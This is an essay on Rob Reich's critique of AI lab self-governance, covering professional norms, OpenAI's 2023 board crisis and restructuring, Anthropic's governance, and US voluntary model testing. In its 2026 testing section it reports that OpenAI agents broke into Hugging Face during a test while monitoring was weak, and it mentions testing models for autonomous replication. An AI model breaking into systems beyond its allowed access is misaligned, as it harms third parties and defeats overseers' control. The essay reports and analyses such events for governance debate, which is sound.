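# Rob Reich on the self-governance of frontier AI labs and its limits

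## Who is Rob Reich, and what does he say AI developers lack?

Rob Reich is an American political philosopher at Stanford University who writes about who should make the rules for artificial intelligence. He focuses mainly on the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies set and enforce many of their own rules, a practice called self-governance or self-regulation. Reich thinks this is not enough and wants democratic governments to pass binding laws. He also wants AI research to become a profession like medicine, whose members face consequences from their colleagues for reckless work, and says researchers have barely begun to build one.

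People often confuse Rob Reich with Robert Reich of Berkeley, the former US Secretary of Labor, who has also written about AI companies. Robert wrote the November 2023 Guardian column "The frantic battle over OpenAI shows that money triumphs in the end", so it is not evidence of what Rob thinks.

### From philanthropy to AI

Reich taught sixth grade in Houston before graduate school. His early books were about democracy and education, and he later wrote about philanthropy. He is an associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and his profile page there, *Rob Reich*, lists *Just Giving* (2018), whose subtitle includes the claim that philanthropy "is failing democracy".

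Reich came to AI through his students. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, he recalled that Stanford undergraduates in the early 2010s were leaving the social sciences and humanities for computer science in record numbers. Many arrived at 17 or 18 with their minds made up, then followed what he called a conveyor belt to a startup or a big technology company without thinking much about policy. Reich had no technical training, so he teamed up with Mehran Sahami, who teaches introductory computer science, the largest class on campus, and with the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. Their course on ethics, policy and technological change led to a book, *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* (2021), and then to online classes for people already working in the industry. From April 2024 to January 2025, Reich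 was a senior advisor at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body for advanced AI models.

In *System Error* the three argued that technology companies are so fixated on "optimization" that they often trample on human values. They also described a "race between disruption and democracy", which Reich explained in *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview with his own institute, Stanford HAI. He said that invention regularly outpaces a society's collective ability to regulate it, and that with AI the gap had become very large. He said this made it all the more important to rely on professional norms, which are shared standards of conduct. A practitioner who breaches them loses standing among colleagues, whether or not the breach was illegal.

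Reich told the FAR.AI audience that a democracy ought to lag behind the frontier, because legislators shouldn't write rules for a technology before it has matured and spread (he added that AI has now reached something like that scale). This strengthens his case for norms. If lawmakers are right to wait, and not merely slow, then speeding them up isn't the solution, and every new technology will have some years in which its developers are best placed to restrain it.

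Reich therefore prefers the phrase "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy". By governance he means government law and regulation, and also the norms, standards and responsibilities that a profession works out for itself. His example is watermarking, the practice of putting a detectable mark in AI-generated material. A government could easily pass a law that requires watermarks, but it could not write the technical standard, partly because it lacks the expertise and partly because, in his view, that is not a lawmaker's job. Without a standard from people in the field, the law would be "functionally inert". The example is a good argument that law needs professional standards, but it doesn't show how well those standards work without law, which is the main difficulty in Reich's position.

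### An immature profession

Reich told Stanford HAI in June 2022 that AI science is "like a late-stage teenager", newly aware of its powers and still lacking the frontal cortex that might restrain it. Computer science began only in the 1950s and 1960s, he argued, and people with computer science degrees became socially powerful only in the 2000s. Medicine and law have had much longer to settle what a responsible practitioner does and refuses to do.

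Reich's example of a mature field is medicine. Every hospital has an ethics committee, and biomedical researchers have to go through an institutional review board, which weighs the risks to the people in a study. Someone who makes a drug in a garage can't test it on the neighbours unless the Food and Drug Administration approves the trial. By contrast, someone who builds an AI model can train and deploy it however they like, and share it with people who mean harm.

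The contrast was fair in 2022, but much of the medical side of it is law. The Food and Drug Administration is a government agency. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that review boards grew out of a condition on public research money. The principles behind the boards come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Governments pushed doctors and biomedical researchers to grow up, usually after a scandal. Reich cites Tuskegee himself, and would rather AI scientists didn't wait for a scandal of their own. He also doubts that anyone can export medicine's norms to AI wholesale.

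Many companies had written codes of conduct by 2022, but Reich thought these did little to fill the gap. He gave an example of bad science, a tool that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime. If one company refuses to build it and a competitor does, the public still faces the same tool, and society is "no better off for the gold star affixed to an individual company". A code begins to matter once it becomes the practice of a whole industry, or a norm that responsible researchers carry from job to job.

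Three years later he saw little sign of that. In the 2025 talk, his example of "preposterously immature standards" was red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. He said that every company makes up a procedure, calls it red teaming and puts it on its website, and that there is no common practice for comparing their efforts.

The month before the 2022 interview, Reich had helped draft a remedy in a post, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). It dealt with the release of foundation models, large models such as GPT-3 that people can adapt to many uses. Developers' policies varied widely. Meta favoured broadly open release, OpenAI gave the public access only through an interface it controlled, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models. Reich and his three co-authors objected to each developer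 deciding alone, because one careless release could do wide harm and the commercial pressure to move quickly leads organisations in general to underinvest in responsible AI.

They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. An outside researcher who wanted access to a model would submit a proposal of two or three pages with an ethics statement. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would read it. The board would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request, and norms would develop case by case.

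The developer would then make the final decision. It could go against the board's advice, and the penalty would be that the wider community knew. Liang and colleagues warned that a board dominated by developers would be unlikely to win public trust, "and rightfully so", yet their design let developers overrule the board. It also covered only research access, not products for ordinary users. The design seems a sensible way to work out what the norms should be, but it would restrain a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead only to the extent that the company dislikes being seen to ignore advice.

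An occasion for peer censure arose within weeks. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model called GPT-4chan on posts from a notoriously racist board of the forum 4chan and had it post tens of thousands of messages there without disclosing that it was a bot. According to Fortune (2022), the head of Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the model, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and announced restrictions on access. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete instance of harm. On June 21, according to The Gradient (2022), Reich and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of people signed it.

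In the interview that HAI published the next day, Reich asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist who had been cast out of respectable science over a model. He said almost no one could. The statement on GPT-4chan looks like an attempt to impose at least some professional penalty for a bad deployment. But it came after the bot had done its posting, and a list of signatures is a much milder penalty than the closure of a laboratory. In March 2025, Reich asked the FAR.AI audience to name a developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a norm without breaking the law. He said he was still waiting for an answer, so by his own reckoning the censure of Kilcher did not qualify.

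### The CRISPR comparison

Reich's model of a norm with real penalties comes from CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. In the 2025 version of a story he has told many times, Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her part in the discovery, at first saw only benefits. Then she had a nightmare in which Hitler expressed an interest in her work. She called other leading researchers together, and about six months later they published an article asking scientists to refrain voluntarily from using CRISPR on human embryos until safeguards had been discussed more broadly. A Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, later used it on embryos anyway. No conference would let him speak, no journal would publish his papers, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

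Reich wants AI scientists to copy a fairly specific example. The most eminent people in the field spoke up first, before any disaster, and set a limit that anyone could recognise. The people who ran the conferences and journals then attached serious penalties to crossing it.

The obvious problem with the norm is that He Jiankui broke it. In The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'*, a commentator sympathetic to Reich admits that scientific self-government is no guarantee against such breaches, but calls it a reasonable start because peer pressure might give laws and institutions time to develop. One breach is poor evidence that the norm was useless, because its successes would be experiments that nobody ran, and those are hard to count.

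The Chinese court that sentenced He Jiankui to prison in 2019 convicted him of practising medicine illegally for editing the embryos. In 2022 Reich described the prison sentence as the final stage of the scientist's downfall. In 2025 Reich wrongly said the imprisonment was "for separate reasons", which would leave exclusion by colleagues as the only penalty for the embryo work. Because scientists and the state punished the same act, we can't tell from the case how much the scientists' disapproval alone would have deterred the next person.

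A member of the FAR.AI audience suggested instead that He Jiankui had no idea why the world was appalled, because the standards around him had developed so differently. If so, two separate sets of professional norms could also form in AI, especially if democracies set up bodies that exclude China. Reich replied that He Jiankui had done postdoctoral training at Stanford and contributed actively to global CRISPR research. This is good evidence that the norm had reached him, but it also raises doubts about how well the norm worked, since he broke it after training close to its source. Reich said he had nothing especially novel to offer on rival systems of norms, beyond keeping up scientific dialogue outside government where geopolitics blocks dialogue between governments.

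### Review as a condition of funding

Reich recommends one experiment with AI research itself, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), though he did not co-write the papers on it. The reviewers set out to close a gap in the medical model. Under US rules, institutional review boards consider risks to the people in a study but not the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, so a project on an algorithm may never come before a board. ESR reviewers consider risks to society, and researchers who win a grant from HAI don't get the money until they have completed the review.

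In the procedure Bernstein and colleagues describe, applicants first write a short statement naming the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then say what principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies those principles. The designers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then explain why it was unlikely. At least two faculty members from different disciplines read each proposal, and the panel either clears it or asks for changes. For example, one team that wanted to measure stress at work had promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features, and after further discussion the team committed to explaining its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project.

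The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six large and 35 small. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) published an evaluation of the process in *Ethics and Society Review*. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

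This result is encouraging for such a light procedure, but tentative. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, because the survey went only to the leaders of the 35 small projects and 23 replied. Nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied to the programme because it included the review. "Influenced the design" is also the researchers' own judgement, and it doesn't show that the projects did less harm. The review has continued, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One of its founders, the bioethicist David Magnus, said in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that the biggest challenge is scale, because doing 4,000 reviews is very different from doing 35 or 40.

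This kind of review would be harder to enforce at frontier labs. A professor needs the grant, but a company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to satisfy. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a firm could tie a similar review to something else its researchers want, such as permission to hire. That might well improve the research, but the company would still control the review and could waive it whenever a project became important enough.

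### Scientists who answer to companies

Reich anticipated this problem in 2021, when he responded in *Redesigning AI*, a Boston Review forum led by the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to Stanford HAI's summary, he argued that the trend of leaving critical questions to AI scientists who answer to corporate leaders should be reversed, and that the frontier of AI science should be in universities. His objection also applies to professional norms, which require employees to put their colleagues' standards above their employer's wishes. That is hard to do when the employer pays them, supplies their computing power and decides what they may publish.

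In a November 2022 Guardian article on students who use AI to write their essays, he nonetheless called for technology companies and AI developers to agree to self-regulate, according to HAI's summary. This was probably a stopgap rather than a reversal of his position in the 2021 piece. Soon after the release of ChatGPT he told Tech & Learning, in *Free AI Writing Tools Can Write Essays in Minutes*, that progress had "far outpaced any capacity for regulation to meaningfully keep pace". An agreement among developers would also address his complaint about gold stars for single companies. He had said in the June interview that responsible AI needs outside regulation as well, with auditing agencies and civil society groups able to hold companies to account.

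By 2025 Reich had a more specific proposal. He urged technically skilled people to get elected to the boards that run the big AI research conferences, chiefly NeurIPS and ICML, where reputations in the field are made, and to change what the field rewards. He didn't want the government to do this, and said it would be a mistake for NeurIPS to take instructions from the Department of Commerce. As evidence that the field was rewarding the wrong work, he said that fewer than 10% of the abstracts of NeurIPS papers from 2023 and 2024 contain "safety" or "security", while the overwhelming majority of the papers are about advancing capabilities. He called this a "terrible allocation of human talent".

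The figure is his own rough estimate. A search for two words misses papers on interpretability or robustness whose abstracts use neither, and it picks up papers that mention safety only in passing. The other 90% is not all capabilities research either, since the conference also accepts theory and work on fairness. A better count might change the figure considerably, but the change would have to be very large before safety and capabilities looked evenly matched.

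A bigger worry for the plan is that conferences can influence only people who want to publish there, and frontier labs are less interested in publishing than they used to be. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) describes DeepMind withholding the technical details of its leading models and delaying papers for six months, and Meta drastically cutting the research unit whose launch Mark Zuckerberg had announced at NeurIPS ten years earlier. He Jiankui lost access to journals and conferences, which meant nearly everything to an academic biologist, but an engineer whose best work is a trade secret would lose much less. The FAR.AI questioner who raised the CRISPR case had first described someone with even less at stake, a founder who builds a billion-dollar startup on defence-related AI with no regard for safety and answers to no professional body.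 Reich's reply discussed the biologist but did not return to the founder.

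## Can a lab's corporate structure keep it to its public mission?

A founder who answers to no professional body may still answer to a board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an unusual legal structure that lets people other than their investors choose most or all of the directors, in the hope that those directors will put the public mission ahead of profit when the two conflict.

Reich has said little in public about whether corporate structure can keep a lab to its mission. He discussed OpenAI and Anthropic on the podcast Pretrained, in an undated interview that is probably from after October 2025. The episode summary mentions the "corporate-form gymnastics" behind OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The phrase sounds sceptical,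 but it may be the hosts' rather than his. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. His earlier work on philanthropy is a better guide to his views, because a charity controls OpenAI.

### OpenAI's original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a public charity was the best way to pursue this mission.

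Building such systems cost far more than donors were giving, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* calls this a "hybrid capped profit" structure. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

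OpenAI's nonprofit board had the final say. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove members, which left the board "answerable only to itself", according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat, LAist reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the board's power as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

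### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the sixth director, resigned from the company the same day.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned, according to LegalTech News (2024). They included Sutskever and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. According to Fast Company Middle East's *A management expert explains how OpenAI’s nonprofit-corporate hybrid model works*, Altman was back five days after his dismissal,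 and three of the directors who had sought it resigned. D'Angelo was the only one of those directors who stayed.

The lawyer Alexander Reid told Reuters that only judges or state attorneys general could force such a board to step down or change, according to his firm, BakerHostetler (2023). No judge or attorney general did so. The directors still had legal control of the company, but they gave way because it was about to lose nearly all its staff. Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. Many of them also had money at stake in a pending sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

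Some observers mainly blamed the directors. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, drew a lesson in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023) about boards that lack a broad range of relevant experience. Fortune (2023) described OpenAI's board as small and inexperienced. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for the new board, found that the old board had acted within its discretion but had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. If these observers are right, a more capable board could have used the same powers successfully.

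Others thought the powers had never been worth much. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker (2023), "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (*Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business at Georgetown University, told Fortune that the nonprofit structure had been sensible but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps "just too great".

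The directors' silence clearly hurt them, and a full explanation might have kept some of the staff on their side. But it wouldn't have removed Microsoft's offer or the share sale. A safeguard is weak if it works only when the directors make no mistakes in a week when nearly everyone with money or expertise is against them.

The crisis is less useful as a test of whether a board could stop a dangerous product. WilmerHale concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the firing. Toner and McCauley have since written that Altman's behaviour undermined the board's oversight of safety protocols, so even the people closest to the decision disagree about why it was made.

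### Philanthropy as private power

In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power. Rich donors use private money to influence public matters such as schools, and the people affected can't vote them out. Unlike a business, a foundation also has no customers to lose if it serves people badly. American law allows it to last forever and to keep following the donor's wishes after the donor dies.

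Taxpayers help pay for charitable gifts. If a donor whose income is taxed at 35% deducts a gift of $1 million, the gift costs the donor $650,000 and the treasury loses the other $350,000. Reich thinks citizens who subsidise private power in this way may expect it to meet democratic standards, and that big donors deserve scrutiny as well as gratitude.

Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, because he thinks they can do things that companies and governments find hard. Companies need returns fairly soon and politicians need to win the next election, while a foundation can pay for a risky social experiment that may take decades. If the experiment works, a democratic government can decide whether to adopt it for everyone.

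The book also describes how John D. Rockefeller sought a charter from Congress for his foundation in the 1910s. Critics called the plan a threat to democracy. His side offered to cap the foundation's assets, limit its lifespan and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto its trustees, terms few donors would offer today. Congress still didn't grant the charter, and Rockefeller got one from New York State without those conditions.

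For OpenAI, the main implication of the book is that control by a charity is not democratic control, though this is an inference that should not be attributed to Reich. If the board had won in November 2023, four people whom the public had no part in choosing would have decided who led a company whose mission concerns all of humanity. Their motives may have been excellent, but Reich's criticism of foundations doesn't depend on bad motives.

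Reich's defence of foundations also does not apply well to frontier labs. The rest of the country can wait to see whether a foundation's new kind of school works, but a powerful model may affect everyone before any government has decided anything about it.

The tax argument is weaker here because most of OpenAI's money has come from investors, who get no charitable deduction for it. But the nonprofit is tax-exempt, and experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the restructuring could revive worries about misuse of that exemption.

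### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have turned the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that made grants, as the litigator Tyler Whitmer explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Whitmer was a main author of Not For Private Gain, an open letter of April 2025 that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Fortune noted that both had a say because California's attorney general oversees charitable assets in the state and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. Reich is not among the letter's listed signatories.

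The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, Whitmer called the concession largely meaningless because OpenAI still planned to convert its business into a PBC. The old subsidiary had to put the mission first, whereas a PBC's directors ordinarily have to weigh its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, which gives them a lawful reason to compromise on the mission.

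The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, then worth some $130 billion, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The plan removed the caps on investors' profits. In exchange, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

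Whitmer considers these terms a real improvement on the first proposal, which he called "flagrant misappropriation", but he still thinks the public suffered a "poignant loss" when the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over AGI. He also told 80,000 Hours that the committee relies on four volunteer directors. They can legally stop a launch, as the old board could legally fire Altman, but they would face similar pressure from the people whose work and money depended on the launch.

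CalMatters' experts saw many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge. An obvious one is through shared directors, since all but one of the foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too. Delaware's terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on that board. Even then, most of the people supervising the company for the charity could also be running it.

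The attorneys general, who are elected officials with legal authority over charities, did get results. By the standards of *Just Giving* (again an inference), their involvement is the most democratic part of OpenAI's structure. They were able to intervene because OpenAI began as a charity, so they would have much less legal basis to act on a lab that began as an ordinary company. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought a private lawsuit against OpenAI and lost after a trial that began in April 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

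### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A charity has never controlled Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, and a small group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement in the company's filing to go public that October. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a higher share price shouldn't tempt them. Their power has no end date, though it can be amended.

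The filing also gives the founders 50.1% of the vote through a single "Class F" share. Founder LLC, whose members are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six others, holds the share, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. That majority applies to general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the directors, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The founders lose this special vote once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The public has been able to buy shares since November 19, 2026, but can't outvote the founders.

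This protects Anthropic from impatient investors better than OpenAI's old structure did, since an outsider who dislikes a costly safety decision can't buy enough votes to reverse it. It is much less clear who would protect the mission from the founders. The trust's directors could in principle dismiss Amodei, but Mowshowitz (2026), after a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and chief executive could defeat the board only by threatening to leave, whereas the same alliance at Anthropic has a legal way to overrule the trust.

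Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. No voting arrangement removes that pressure, because even trustees with no shares can conclude that the mission requires the company to keep up.

eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, perhaps $70 billion, to a public benefit fund. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary foundation, it won't be legally required to give away some of its money every year or disclose its tax filings. Sarah Wolfolds, who researches nonprofits at Cornell, pointed out that Anthropic therefore keeps control of the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. In *Just Giving*, Reich already considers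 ordinary foundations too unaccountable, so by the book's standards this fund would presumably be worse, however well Anthropic spends the money.

### Two opposite diagnoses

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined OpenAI's board cautiously optimistic that its approach could be a model for other companies. Their experience persuaded them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments should start building effective regulation. They are not neutral, having lost their fight with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the way they lost supports their conclusion. The board had about as much formal power as a board can have, and it lasted less than a week after firing him. Federal policy has since moved toward self-governance. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that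 AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards.

Fried and Reiter (2026) see the opposite danger, in self-appointed guardians who can override investors. Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, made a related argument on a Lawfare podcast. He said that if a structure investors like helps OpenAI attract capital and talent, the company may build AGI better than it otherwise could, and society could gain too. Investors do at least notice when directors waste money or act on a whim. But if a model does widespread harm, investors bear only part of it, and people who own no shares bear the rest.

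Both diagnoses have some evidence behind them. Toner and McCauley's fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when pressure from investors and staff defeated the board. Fried and Reiter's worry applies more to Anthropic, where seven founders and a handful of trustees can ignore the shareholders almost completely. *Just Giving* gives a reader grounds to share Fried and Reiter's suspicion of self-appointed guardians, but not to hand the decision to investors, whom the public didn't choose either. Reich has recently favoured a check from outside the company. When he joined an advisory group to California's governor in September 2026, he said he wanted "independent assessment and oversight of AI systems" (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*).

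## What can voluntary commitments to government achieve?

AI companies have already accepted one outside check, government testing. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined them in September. No law required the companies to keep these commitments.

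In his FAR.AI talk, Reich described the central promise as access to the newest models before deployment, for testing and evaluation. The tests would mainly concern national security, including whether a model could help someone get biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself without human help ("autonomous replication"). But in the text published in July 2023, the companies promised internal and external testing before release, partly by independent experts, without specifically promising to give a government agency their models.

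The government also had no agency to do the testing. Soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Reich said the agreements also set out how access would work and when anyone could share information about the tests. The agreements turned a general promise into a procedure, but at first they covered only two companies, and either could have left without breaking a law.

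### Inside the institute

Congress never authorised or funded the AISI. The Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change" from its existing budget. Stanford lent Reich to the government at no cost, and when he arrived in April 2024 he was roughly the fifth person on the staff. By the summer the team had 20 to 25 people.

He described three areas of work. The first was to develop the science of AI safety, including sounder ways to measure what a model can do and how likely it is to cause particular harms. The second was to design the tests and run them under the company agreements. The third was to spread good practice at home and abroad. In November 2024, the institute helped launch an international network of similar bodies with ten founding members.

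Reich hoped the first area would replace each company's own red teaming methods with tests that others could repeat. If two companies attack their models in different ways and both report nothing alarming, nobody can tell which model is safer. The institute could bring together the experts, most of whom worked for the companies, to agree on common tests.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute could not make anyone use the tests. "It is not a regulatory body," Reich said in a 2024 interview with Stanford Impact Labs, *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. In 2025 he said its role was to inform the policymakers who might write rules. He thought they needed the information because private companies had built frontier models with venture capital, which left the government with little chance to understand them. He suggested that this might be a first for a frontier technology in American history.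 That claim is debatable, since public money paid for much of the earlier research on neural networks, but the government did depend on the companies for access to their best models.

The institute's agenda also seems to have narrowed. In 2024, Reich's examples of questions it might help answer included whether a model would amplify bias and discrimination. By 2025, he was describing tests focused "relatively narrowly" on national security. He thought this focus had helped the institute survive the change of president, because the Trump administration had as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons. This was probably good politics, but it left the institute with less to offer people with more ordinary worries about AI.

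### Why companies agree to tests

Reich told the FAR.AI audience that the 2023 commitments were "not a difficult negotiation", because the companies wanted them. He had no direct knowledge of the talks and inferred this from the companies' interests.

Reich argues that the companies' own staff can see how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how an adversary might misuse them. If the government tests a model before release, the company can credibly say "we are not grading our own homework". If a disaster follows, it can also point to an outside examination with the official backing of the US government, which may reduce its liability. The company gets both benefits without being forced to take part. Reich thought these incentives were as strong in March 2025 as in 2023, and said that to the best of his knowledge no company had left the arrangement.

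This convincingly explains why companies join, but it gives much less reason to expect them to act on a bad result. Suppose the testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. The company can delay the launch and lose customers to a rival, or it can dispute the finding and go ahead. Its reputation improved because it agreed to the test, and it may keep much of that benefit after launching if the public never learns what the testers found.

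Concern about liability can also discourage testing. A clean result helps a company in court, but a warning it ignored would help the other side show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that reasons this way has a reason to welcome tests it expects to pass and avoid ones that might put a serious problem on record. The fact that no company had left by March 2025 is therefore only modest evidence that the arrangement works. The evidence would be much stronger if the institute had asked a company to hold back a valuable model and the company had agreed.

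Some evidence from 2026 shows what companies do when caution would slow them down, though it concerns their own testing and not the institute's. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test. The New York Times later reported that employees had warned OpenAI's management months earlier that it was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. Görgen recounts that they were told testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28. So companies do sometimes hold back a model when no law requires it. By then, though, the break-in was a public scandal, and it's hard to know whether OpenAI would have halted the rollout otherwise.

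While he was at the institute, Reich also worried that people would come to see it as a "safety certification agency". He said the staff were "always at pains" to deny this, because they ran a narrow range of tests for specific risks that had no bearing on a model's ordinary uses. A model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still give dangerous medical advice.

A disclaimer may not stop the public from mistaking government testing for government approval, because companies value the tests partly for the government's name. The more reassuring it is to hear that the government examined a company's model, the more likely the public is to think the government approved it. The institute could have reduced this confusion by publishing what it tested, what it left out and what it found, but a company that can withdraw at any time has some influence over how much the institute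 publishes.

### A new name and an executive order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. That requirement ended with the change of president, but the voluntary testing survived. When Reich spoke that March, most of the institute's staff were still there, and he hoped the work would continue.

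In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation. CAISI remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with companies and testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Those are reasonable jobs for a commerce department, but the same small body now had to examine American companies and defend their interests. No statute had created the institute, so the administration could change its mission without asking Congress.

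A year later, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a new voluntary framework. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers "may—but are not required to" give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The firm adds that assessments may build on CAISI's existing work. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that agencies will use classified tests to measure a model's hacking abilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

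An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry, but said companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order expressly states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), by contrast, argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the administration had created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory.

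### The export-control episode

Within two weeks, the government showed how much power it had outside the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use of both models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

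The episode complicates Reich's account of why companies cooperate. He said they do so because they benefit from being tested, and he called the framework "non-coercive". After June 2026 they also had reason to fear what the government might do to a company it distrusted. This could make voluntary testing more effective, since a company that ignores a serious warning now risks losing access to foreign customers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

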